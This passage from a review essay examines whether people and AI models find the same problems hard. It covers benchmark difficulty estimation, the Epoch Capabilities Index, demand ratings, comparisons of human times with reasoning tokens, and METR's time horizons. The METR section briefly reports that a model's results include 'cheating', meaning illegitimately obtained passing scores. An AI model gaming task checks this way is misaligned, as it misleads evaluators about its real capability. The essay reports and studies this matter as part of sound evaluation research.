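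Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, estimated the difficulty of 35,550 benchmark questions from the answers of 30 language models. Their method differs from item response theory but has a similar aim. A question's difficulty score rises when competent models fail it, a model's competence score rises when it solves difficult questions, and the calculation repeats until both settle. Twenty people also judged which question was harder in each of 70 pairs. With models of all sizes in the pool, the estimates matched the majority judgement on 90% of pairs. Estimates from pools of similarly sized models matched it on only 39% to 64%, where chance would give 50%.

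Much of this apparent difference in how populations rank questions may arise because a pool cannot rank questions that all its members solve or all fail. The pool of large models put 58% of the questions in the "overly easy" category, while the small and medium-sized pools each put more than 30% in the "impossible" one. Similarly, the Rasch model cannot compare two items if no solver gets exactly one of them right. Results from a uniform pool may therefore leave the order undetermined rather than support a different order.

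Another test by Zhang and colleagues supports this explanation. They removed half of the models at random, which would normally leave a range of sizes, and the new ranking of questions correlated at 0.94 with the original. The choice of statistical method also mattered, as a one-parameter item response model matched the majority judgement on only 50% of the pairs.

A difficulty estimate can be stable across subsets of questions and still depend on the solvers. In *Lost in Benchmarks*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted an item response model to the answers of 12 language models on 41,871 questions, then refitted it to random subsets of the questions. The new difficulty estimates correlated with the originals at 0.74 to 0.95, and the paper concludes that the method finds "highly consistent intrinsic properties" of the items. But every fit used answers from the same 12 models, so the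 experiment could not show whether the estimates depend on the solvers.

In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimated difficulty from the results of 12 models that ranged from very weak to very strong. The estimates stayed stable when they left out one model at a time. However, all 12 were language models, so the result supports a shared order of difficulty only among language models.

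### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI uses a similar method to compare AI models that never took the same tests. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the original method, which estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark:

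expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and one model scores 88% on the first and 50% on the second. The second benchmark is then 2 units harder. If another model takes only the second benchmark and scores 88%, it is 2 units more capable than the first model. The formula predicts that it would score 98% on the first benchmark.

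Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, so these indirect comparisons are essential. They used the average score on each benchmark because results for single questions were often unavailable. The difficulties therefore describe whole benchmarks, which may contain both easy and hard questions. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them yet. Where all scores are close to zero, the curve is nearly flat, and even a large difference in difficulty has little effect on the scores.

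The scale has no natural zero or unit. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch AI fixes it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) announced a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. That is 24 points above GPT-5, slightly more than the 20 points between the two reference models, but the score does not indicate which tasks the model can do. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) contrasts this scale with those tied to an outside quantity, such as the time people take.

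The scale also depends partly on technical choices. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a new version with better-justified estimates of uncertainty. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) then identified a problem with perfect scores, which no finite capability can produce on this kind of curve. If the slope is 1, a score of 99% puts a model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above.

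A single scale also assumes that benchmarks have the same relative difficulty for all models. Ho and colleagues found exceptions that amount to differential functioning between model families. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and some did worse on SWE-bench Verified. The formula still explained 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, so a shared order is a good approximation for these models.

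The exceptions matter most when models have similar scores. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 on the general index but trails it 164 to 167 on software engineering. Which model counts as more capable therefore depends on the mix of benchmarks. The index also doesn't measure how hard the benchmarks are for people, because it uses only AI models' results.

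### Rating tasks by their demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) argues that item response theory suits people better than AI systems, because human populations change slowly, whereas every new generation of models can change the difficulty estimates. The paper instead rates each question's demands, regardless of who solves it.

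The ADeLe test battery contains 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Each question has a level from 0 to 5 or above on 18 scales. Eleven scales concern cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, and five concern fields of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, or how unusual the question is, and volume, which reflects how long it takes to answer. Rubrics describe each level with three examples, and the language model GPT-4o applied them to the whole battery.

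In one example, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The solver has to say where Sally will look for it. This question may be level 4 for reasoning about other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. The volume scale also separates the length of a question from its other demands. Getting all ten simple additions on a page right is harder than getting one right, but it requires no more advanced arithmetic.

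A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that demand no higher level on any other scale. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural science and gets 62% of the relevant questions right. If the test contained 500 copies of each level 5 question, its accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. Adding other models to the study would not change its ability either.

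These profiles can also explain why people and models might disagree about which of items A and B is harder. If A requires everyday knowledge and B requires advanced mathematics, each group may succeed on the item that matches its abilities, and neither item has to be harder overall. The claim of a shared order then applies to each scale separately, so solvers should do worse as one demand rises and the others stay low. This claim is weaker than a single order for all tasks, but it is still testable. For 15 language models, the ratings predicted success on questions from unfamiliar benchmarks better than methods that used the question text directly.

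### Do the ratings describe tasks or analysts?

Five people who applied the rubrics agreed well, with an average of 0.83 on an index where 0.7 is usually considered good. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the common ratings these people then settled on for each question. This agreement shows that the rubrics are clear, but people with similar backgrounds may share a mistaken view of what a question requires. Zhou and colleagues accept that there is "no ground truth in the levels".

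The definitions of several scales refer to people. Volume is based on the logarithm of the time a fully competent human needs for a task, and everyday knowledge is what most people in a society pick up. Atypicality depends on how likely a question is to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks and tests, so it reflects what people have written as much as the question itself.

The other scales have the same problem as relational complexity, in that they depend on how the rater expects a solver to proceed. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes the demands as what "a fully competent solver must satisfy" to answer correctly, but two competent solvers may need different abilities. A rater who expects players of Number Scrabble to add up digits will give it some quantitative demand, while one who expects them to draw the magic square may rate it higher on spatial reasoning and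 lower on arithmetic.

The successful predictions are the best evidence that the ratings are more than opinion. However, language models learn from human writing, so they may find the same things difficult that human raters, or GPT-4o following human examples, rate as demanding. Successfully predicting the results of a solver not trained on human writing would be stronger evidence that the levels are properties of the tasks.

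### Calibrating the scales to the world's population

Level 3 on one scale may not be as hard as level 3 on another. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) propose making levels comparable by tying each one to the share of the world's population that would succeed at it. If each level cut this share by a factor of ten, 10% of people would succeed at level 1, 1% at level 2 and 0.1% at level 3.

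Researchers collected results on individual questions from reasoning tests and from school tests such as PISA and TIMSS. The test takers were not representative of the world's population, so the researchers used language models to estimate how that population would do on each question. They gave the models the question, its success rate and a description of the test takers, and told them to account for differences in age, education, language and health.

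One more level reduced the estimated share of people who succeed by a factor of about 32 for volume, 17 for attention and 5 for knowledge, but hardly changed it for comprehension (a factor of about 1). Two more levels of volume would therefore reduce the share about a thousandfold. For reasoning about other minds, success rose with the level, probably because there were few questions at the higher levels. The original levels are therefore a poor basis for comparing difficulty across scales.

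The new calibration is uncertain too. Romero and colleagues tested the method by having language models predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, such as its younger members. On one set of reasoning tests, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS, they were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true results was about 0.5 to 0.7, lower than the 0.83 or so for the subgroups' unadjusted results. Nobody can check the estimates for the whole world this way, because no test has used a representative sample of humanity.

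Romero and colleagues deny that using people as the reference makes the scales circular. They compare it to choosing the average human foot as a unit of length and then measuring other objects with it. But a table that is longer than a chair is longer in any unit, while a different reference population can change the order of items by difficulty as well as the unit. Item B is harder than item A when difficulty is calibrated to people, but easier when it is calibrated to the AI models in the same example.

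## Whether people and AI models find the same problems hard

Items A and B, which people and AI models rank in opposite orders, are invented. Since 2025, several research groups have given the same real problems to people and models. Some compare success rates. Others compare effort, measured by response time for people and by the number of reasoning tokens (those written before the final answer) for models. Seconds and tokens have no common unit, so the effort comparisons can't test whether a problem has one difficulty value for everybody, but they can test whether people and models rank problems in the same order.

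### Response times and reasoning tokens

Andrea de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, gave people and reasoning models seven types of problem: sums in digits, sums in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive reasoning, and the coloured-grid puzzles of Chollet's ARC. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, they measured the models' effort in tokens rather than time because a model's speed depends more on its hardware than on its effort.

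Problems that took people longer also tended to take the model DeepSeek-R1 more tokens. According to *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026), the correlation between human time and token count averaged 0.57 within a problem type and was 0.97 between the averages for the seven types. Sums took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, while ARC puzzles took the most of both.

The 0.97 figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from only seven averages, and most solvers would need more work for a grid puzzle than for adding a few small numbers. The correlation of 0.57 is a better test of a shared order of difficulty because it compares similar problems. At 0.57, one measure accounts for about a third of the variation in the other.

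People and models can also find the same type of problem hard but differ on which problems within that type are harder. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the data for 400 ARC puzzles. The rank correlation between human times and token counts was only 0.16 to 0.30 for five reasoning models. It was −0.05 for DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length before answering.

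### The dispute over reasoning tokens

The journal PNAS, which published the study, also published three criticisms of it in early 2026, each with a reply from de Varda and colleagues. Marin Dujmović compared a bird with a car to argue that two systems can behave alike without sharing a mechanism. De Varda and colleagues replied that the correlation is a fact about behaviour and needs an explanation whatever the mechanisms are. Dujmović's point is correct but does not count against a shared order of difficulty, since two solvers can find the same problems hard for different reasons.

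Ivan Vankov and colleagues raised a more serious problem. They varied the reasoning-effort setting of the model GPT-OSS-120B and found that its accuracy hardly changed on five of six tasks. The model also wrote long passages about trivial problems such as 2 + 2. They suggested that models learn in training how much text usually goes with each kind of problem. If so, a token count would reflect how hard a problem looks rather than how much work it needs. De Varda and colleagues replied that reasoning length is related to accuracy and varies with known sources of difficulty, such as the number of digits in a sum.

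A third critic, Hu, argued that the written reasoning may be "performative scaffolding", text that helps a model produce its next words but does not record its actual computation. De Varda and colleagues answered that the length of the reasoning can track human effort even if the text does not faithfully record the computation. De Varda says that the reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right, and concludes that the actual computation probably does not take place in language.

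Hu and Wang tested whether the correlation depends on the effort setting. They ran two sizes of GPT-OSS at low, medium and high effort on six of the seven types, leaving out ARC. The correlation between the averages for each type was about 0.89 at every setting, and the correlations within types hardly changed either. But the setting had little effect on how much the models wrote, and almost none on sums. Hu and Wang note that a stable correlation is uninformative if the setting doesn't change the length of the reasoning, but they still conclude that training fixes how a model divides its effort among problems and that the setting only limits the total. This may be true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it, and their statistical tests were inconclusive.

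Their comparison of sums is more informative. They compared subtraction with addition, sums that need a carry with sums that don't, three numbers with two, and two digits with one. The models wrote more for the version that is harder for people in 47 of 48 comparisons. This count overstates the evidence somewhat, because the 48 comparisons use the same sums at three settings that barely differed. But the larger model also matched people on when carrying matters. Carrying reliably slowed people when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words, and the model showed the same pattern. This is hard to explain by a general habit of writing more about problems that look difficult.

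### Agreement within families and reversal between them

The strongest evidence against a shared order comes from Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*. They used 100 small puzzles, 20 from each of five families:

- reaching 24 with four given numbers, as in 4 × 6 × (3 − 2)
- finding a shortest path through a maze
- placing rooks on a board with forbidden squares so that no two share a row or column
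- finding a cell in Minesweeper that must be safe, or one that must contain a mine
- finding a legal place for a digit in a small Sudoku.

The 104 participants got 90.5% of the puzzles right. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each attempted every puzzle 100 times at low effort, and at least 98% of their answers were valid. Success rates this high are a poor measure of difficulty, so the comparison uses the median time of correct human answers and the median token count of valid model answers, both on a logarithmic scale.

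| Correlation | Average within a family | All 100 puzzles together |
|---|---|---|
| People with each model | 0.59 to 0.72 | −0.51 to −0.32 |
| Models with one another | 0.60 to 0.72 | 0.76 to 0.88 |

Within a family of puzzles, people and a model agreed on which puzzles were harder about as well as the models agreed with one another. Across all the puzzles, however, those that took people longer tended to take the models fewer tokens, mainly because reaching 24 was the hardest family for people and the easiest for every model. Mazes were the hardest for the models and easier than average for people, which also contributed.

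The correlation can be positive within each family and negative overall. In an invented example, each step towards reaching 24 takes a person 10 seconds and a model 25 tokens, while each step through a maze takes a person 2 seconds and a model 60 tokens.

| Puzzle | Steps | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach 24, first | 4 | 40 seconds | 100 tokens |
| Reach 24, second | 5 | 50 seconds | 125 tokens |
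| Reach 24, third | 6 | 60 seconds | 150 tokens |
| Maze, first | 10 | 20 seconds | 600 tokens |
| Maze, second | 12 | 24 seconds | 720 tokens |
| Maze, third | 14 | 28 seconds | 840 tokens |

Within each family, the correlation between difficulty for the person and difficulty for the model is exactly 1, because both rise in proportion to the number of steps. Across all six puzzles it is −0.82, because one kind of step is harder for the person and the other kind is harder for the model. If each kind of step were about as hard for a second model as for the first, the two models' difficulties would agree both within and across the families.

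Arithmetic was the least demanding type of problem for people in de Varda and colleagues' study and the hardest family in the other, but the tasks were different. De Varda and colleagues asked people to work out a given calculation. The task in the other study was to reach 24, which requires searching through many possible calculations, and people can try only a few at a time.

The real correlations within families also vary more than the averages suggest. For rooks, they were between 0.77 and 0.86 for all three models. For Sudoku, the correlation between people and GPT was only 0.17, and with 20 puzzles the 95% interval runs from −0.32 to 0.58. The correlation between GPT and Gemini on the same Sudoku puzzles was also low, at 0.24.

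The test conditions may explain some of the reversal, because the models received the puzzles as images and had to give the first correct answer they found. A person's response time includes the time spent looking at a maze, but a model writes no tokens while processing an image, so response time and token count may cover different parts of the work. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the two are different proxies for difficulty.

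### Comparing success rates

Success rates avoid the dispute over what tokens measure. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), Kordi, Nayak and colleagues collected the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six sets of questions, and used the Rasch model to estimate how difficult each question was. They compared these estimates with measures that other researchers use for human difficulty, such as school grade, expert ratings, the length of the question or answer, and the number of steps in the solution.

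Most of the correlations were close to zero, and some were negative. The highest were 0.56 for answer length in MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.49 for the number of steps in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Neither carried over to other sets. For example, the correlation with the number of steps was −0.08 in MATH.

Kordi and colleagues conclude that what makes a task difficult for language models differs from what people consider hard. The data support a more limited conclusion, because none of these measures records whether people answered a question correctly. A school grade shows when pupils usually learn a topic, and an adult may find a question about plants from a later grade no harder than one about magnets from an earlier grade. The measures also did not consistently correlate with one another, so no single ranking of difficulty could have matched them all.

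Examination boards have better data because they try out questions on real candidates. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares such data with Rasch difficulties estimated from 21 models' answers.

| Examination | Questions | Correlation between human and model difficulty | Questions that at least 90% of models solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 75.6% |
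| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.31 | 35.6% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 45.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.39 | 54.6% |

More than 300 medical students had answered each licensing question, so noise in the human data can't explain the low correlation of 0.13. The models' high scores explain part of it. At most two of the 21 models failed each question in the last column. When every model answers every question, the Rasch estimate depends only on how many models fail, so about 500 of the 667 licensing questions could have only three different difficulties, for zero, one or two failures. With so many ties, the models' ranking can't closely match the finer human ranking, even if both have the same underlying order.

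Most of the disagreement was also over questions that were hard for people but easy for the models. Of the third of licensing questions that students found hardest, 70.4% were solved by at least 90% of the models. Very few questions were easy for people and hard for most models, with none in the licensing examination and at most 1.3% in the others. A question that people find easy is therefore likely to be easy for these models too.

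Li and colleagues also asked the models to predict how hard students would find each question. The correlation between a model's predictions and the students' results averaged 0.28, and the best model, GPT-4.1, reached 0.44. The four correlations in the table, which use difficulty estimated from the models' own mistakes, also average 0.28, so the mistakes were about as good a guide as a typical model's predictions. The paper concludes that the mistakes match human difficulty even less well than the predictions do, which is true when they are compared with the best models' predictions.

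A study whose questions were harder for the models found much closer agreement. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) gave 120 people and eight models short stories with the middle missing. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The solver has to decide whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang during a performance. The correct answer is that his phone rang.

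Across 160 stories, the shares of models and people who answered correctly had a correlation of 0.67 after Arthur controlled for story length. People got 82.5% of their answers right on stories that DeepSeek-R1 solved, but only 47.8% on those it failed, about the rate expected from guessing. Neither people nor models scored close to perfect, so their difficulty rankings had more room to match than in the medical examination. But some of the agreement may come from stories with doubtful official answers, which people and models will both tend to miss even if neither finds the reasoning hard.

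### Noise, persistence and missing correlations

Noise can make two orders of difficulty look less alike than they are. If the errors in two measures are independent,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second),

where a measure's reliability is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between the problems. Suppose human times and token counts would have a correlation of 0.9 without noise. If the reliability is 0.1 for single response times and 0.9 for token counts, the observed correlation is only 0.27.

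In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) had 1,854 people and six models decide which of two invented social media posts was more likely to violate a hate-speech policy. The correlation between the time people took and the number of tokens models used was only 0.15 to 0.19 for single decisions, but 0.85 to 0.93 after averaging over all pairs with the same combination of offensive terms. Averaging removes noise, but it also removes the differences between pairs with the same combination of terms, so the higher figures describe agreement about kinds of decision, much like the figure of 0.97 for the seven types of problem.

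Davidson also set the difficulty in advance instead of inferring it from the results. A solver can decide on offensiveness alone when one post is clearly more offensive, but has to weigh other details, such as the replies, when both posts contain the same slur or neither contains one. On the second kind of pair, people took about 31% longer, and the models wrote between 51% and 306% more. The pairs had no official answers, so the models could not have memorised which ones were hard from an answer key.

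Some of the noise comes from the models. In Arthur's experiment, the correlation between the time people took and the number of tokens GPT-OSS-20B generated rose from 0.41 for a single run to 0.55 for an average of 25 runs with some randomness in the model's choices. In single runs, the seven reasoning models had correlations of 0.23 to 0.55. DeepSeek-V3, which is not one of them, had a correlation of 0.20. This was not reliably lower than R1's 0.33, so the study does not show that training a model to reason makes its effort resemble people's.

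*Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation between how long Italian speakers took to answer questions about invented words and how many tokens models used on them. In one trial, participants and models had to say whether "enfi" or "mavinchi" is closer in meaning to "alcolismo" (alcoholism). The study calculated eight correlations, one for each combination of two models (o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1), two prompts and two experiments. Only one was statistically significant, at 0.28 for o4-mini, and one in eight could easily be chance.

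The human choices were consistent: two random halves of the participants agreed closely about each item. But Chen and colleagues had only 50 items in each experiment, so a correlation had to reach about 0.28 to be significant, and they could have missed a weaker one. They suggest that models lack some of the cues people use. Models read text in chunks that depend on how often strings of letters occur. GPT-4o divides the invented word "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", a real Italian ending for small things, but it divides "silargloipe" into four pieces, none of which matches a meaningful part of an Italian word.

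Time and tokens also depend on when a solver gives up. In Wang's reanalysis of the ARC puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed attempts at the same puzzle, whereas the models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. Some people apparently abandoned hard puzzles early, while models that were having trouble kept writing and used more words such as "wait" and "actually". A very hard puzzle can therefore have a short average time because many people abandon it. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem with the five puzzle families by timing only correct answers, but this leaves out the people who found a puzzle too hard. Even when nobody gives up, longer response times do not always mean lower accuracy. In the light-bulb version of 3-SAT, people took longest on formulas that they were relatively good at judging.

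### Shared steps and different costs per step

The invented maze example suggests an explanation for most of these results. Problems in one family require different amounts of the same kind of work, so the same ones are harder for different solvers. Different families require different kinds of work, and how hard each kind is depends on the solver.

This could also explain why de Varda and colleagues found strong agreement between types of problem. If the mazes in the example had 100, 120 and 140 steps, and each step took the same time and number of tokens as before, they would take the person 200 to 280 seconds and the model 6,000 to 8,400 tokens. The correlation across all six puzzles would rise from −0.82 to above 0.99. The models' token counts for sums and for longer reasoning problems differed by roughly a factor of ten or more, enough to outweigh large differences in the time or tokens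 needed per step. The five families of small puzzles took more similar amounts of work, so differences per step could determine their order.

The comparison of sums supports the idea of shared steps most directly, because a carry adds a step for anyone who adds column by column. The weak correlations on ARC are also consistent with it, since ARC puzzles share a format but require different kinds of work. Rooks puzzles differ mainly in board size and the number of rooks, and people and models agreed closely on which were harder.

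But the explanation requires solvers to use similar methods. If people and language models use similar methods and find the same problems hard, it doesn't follow that those problems would be hard for a solver with a different method, such as Gaussian elimination for parity problems.

Counting steps also doesn't explain the results for stories and social media posts, where it isn't clear what the steps would be. Yet the cases that took people longer were, to some extent, the ones that took models longer. This may be because the two options were close, which slows any solver that weighs evidence until one option is clearly ahead. Closeness might be a property of the options, but it also depends on what the solver counts as evidence. People and models may have counted different things as evidence for the invented Italian words.

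No experiment has yet tested the explanation properly. Researchers would have to count the steps in each puzzle before seeing any results, measure how hard each kind of step is for each solver on some puzzles, and use these measurements to predict how other puzzles rank in difficulty, including puzzles that mix two kinds of step. Without such predictions, researchers could always choose the steps afterwards to fit the data. Relational complexity has the same problem.

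### Whether the agreement comes from the problems

As with the ratings of task demands, very close agreement between people and language models would not show that the order of difficulty is a property of the problems themselves. The models may have learned from human writing to spend more words on some problems than on others. Training clearly affects the agreement. Hu and Wang cite an experiment in which small models learned to reason by imitating the written reasoning of larger ones. The small models still wrote long reasoning, but their average correlation with human times was only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated.

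It is also unclear how much the results depend on the generation of the models tested. The study that found the reversal used newer models than the one by de Varda and colleagues, but it also used different puzzles and people, and images instead of text. None of these studies covers the GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5 models. As models improve, their success rates on ordinary examination questions will become less useful for such comparisons, and researchers will have to use harder questions or rely more on token counts.

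A more basic obstacle is the lack of an agreed collection of tasks from which to draw a fair sample. People and models would appear to share an order of difficulty if a study used only sums and ARC puzzles, but to have opposite orders if it used only mazes and the game of reaching 24. Neither pair of tasks is more representative of reasoning in general, so a single correlation across many kinds of task depends heavily on which kinds the researchers included.

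## Human completion time as a difficulty scale for AI

Nobody has a fair sample of all reasoning tasks, but researchers can collect many tasks from a single field, time people on them and test AI systems on the same tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has done this for software and uses the human times as a scale of difficulty for AI. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to complete tasks that an AI system completes in half of its attempts.

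### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. METR later enlarged the collection to 228 tasks. The calculation has four steps:

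1. Software engineers and other skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. If there are no usable times, an expert estimates the length.
2. Each AI system attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
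3. For each system, METR fits a curve to the results: probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the task's length. The fit determines h and β.
4. The 50% time horizon is h, because the formula gives exactly one half when t equals h.

The number β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A system with a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.86 would succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. Each fivefold increase in length divides the odds of success by four. This slope is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

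The formula resembles the Rasch model, but it measures difficulty by the logarithm of human time instead of estimating it from the AI systems' results. It therefore treats tasks that take humans longer as harder for every system, even though h and β may differ between systems. If some long tasks are easier for a system than short ones, this shows up only as a poor fit of the curve.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the system works. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Short tasks also do not add up to a long one. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each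 repair reveals a new problem.

### The values and their uncertainty

In the 2025 paper, the horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 and 110 minutes for o3. The horizon of the leading models had doubled about every 207 days since 2019 (95% interval: 166 to 240 days). By 2026 the best models were close to the upper end of the collection, and the intervals had become very wide. The table combines one figure for Claude Opus 4.6, from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), with three for GPT-5.6 Sol that METR (2026) calculated in June.

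| Model | Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | standard | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | counts as failure (standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | counts as success | over 270 hours | none given |

Cheating here means getting a passing score illegitimately. METR counts 167 working hours a month, so 11,400 hours is more than five years of work. METR does not consider any of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. It also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in an earlier evaluation.

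In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evaluations. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the update adds much longer tasks and tasks that require judgement. In one of these, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

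### What the scale assumes

Someone who believes that difficulty is intrinsic to tasks can treat METR's time horizon as a measurement of something that people and AI systems share. On this view, human completion time shows how hard a task is for both. If this is right, tasks that take people longer should also be harder for AI in other fields, and the horizon should not depend much on which people METR times.

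On a solver-relative reading, the scale requires only that, within a given collection of tasks, human time predicts AI success in much the same way from one model to the next, whatever the reason. Writing for METR, Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, describes the horizon even more modestly, as the amount of serial human labour an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. An employer could use that figure without taking a view on difficulty.

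The software tasks support the modest readings. In the 2025 paper, the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in models' average success rates. But tasks of similar length can differ greatly in difficulty for the same model. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon is therefore mostly an average over tasks the model can do and tasks it can't.

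Human completion time also depends on who does the task. On a small set of real issues from METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI systems did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times did. This makes sense because a model seeing a code base for the first time resembles a contractor more than a maintainer.

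Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, so switching from contractors' times to maintainers' could change which issues rank as harder. If the ratio were constant, the switch would change only the unit. Suppose one issue takes a maintainer 10 minutes and another takes 20. A contractor could need three hours for the first (18 times as long) and an hour and 40 minutes for the second (5 times as long).

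The choice of people can also affect the apparent rate of progress. Kwa and colleagues repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems with estimated times for an engineer who already knows the code base. The horizon doubled about every 70 days on these problems, compared with 143 days for models from the same period on METR's own tasks. Judged by the times METR's contractors took, the estimates were too short for the easiest problems, which makes the weaker models' horizons too short and exaggerates the growth.

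METR measures human difficulty only by how long successful attempts take, so a task that most people fail counts as short if the few who succeed are quick. Of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks in the original collection, 286 succeeded. Kwa defends leaving out the failures by arguing that people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but he accepts that including them would lengthen the estimated task times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that including them would raise the horizons by 28–47%.

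### Equal ratios of time are not equal steps in difficulty

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian tested this assumption with METR's results for 26 AI systems on all 228 tasks. They estimated how hard each task was for the AI systems, then fitted a curve that converts human time into that difficulty. The curve could be steep in some places and flat in others, but it was the same for every system.

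Overall, human time predicted AI difficulty well. AI difficulty rose with human time in close to a straight line, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where the line was nearly flat. A typical half-hour task was hardly more difficult for AI than a typical two-minute one. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

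The flexible curve also predicted results on unfamiliar task families better than a straight line did, by all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian used. It made the most difference for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, moving some of those horizons outside METR's 95% intervals. It changed little for the strongest systems.

Nguyen and Fithian distinguish two requirements for using human completion time as a difficulty scale for AI. Human time must predict AI difficulty, and equal ratios of time must represent equal steps in difficulty all along the scale. A collection of tasks can meet the first requirement overall but fail the second, for example if difficulty is flat over some range of human times. The time horizon could still be read as a measure of intrinsic difficulty, because the order of difficulty does not reverse in that range, but "twice the horizon" would have no fixed meaning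 in terms of difficulty.

The flat region may also reflect the tasks in this collection rather than tasks of that length in general. In an analysis for METR, Alexander Barry points out that only about 230 tasks span lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, so the curve depends heavily on which types of task happen to be common at each length. A few easy families of 20-minute tasks could flatten the curve there. Nguyen and Fithian warn that adding longer tasks could create more flat or steep stretches.

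Their model also gives each AI system an ability on the scale of AI difficulty. When they rescaled these abilities without using the curve to convert them into human time, the results matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's straight-line method may therefore have measured the systems' general ability on these tasks, and its minutes and hours may be little more than labels for that ability.

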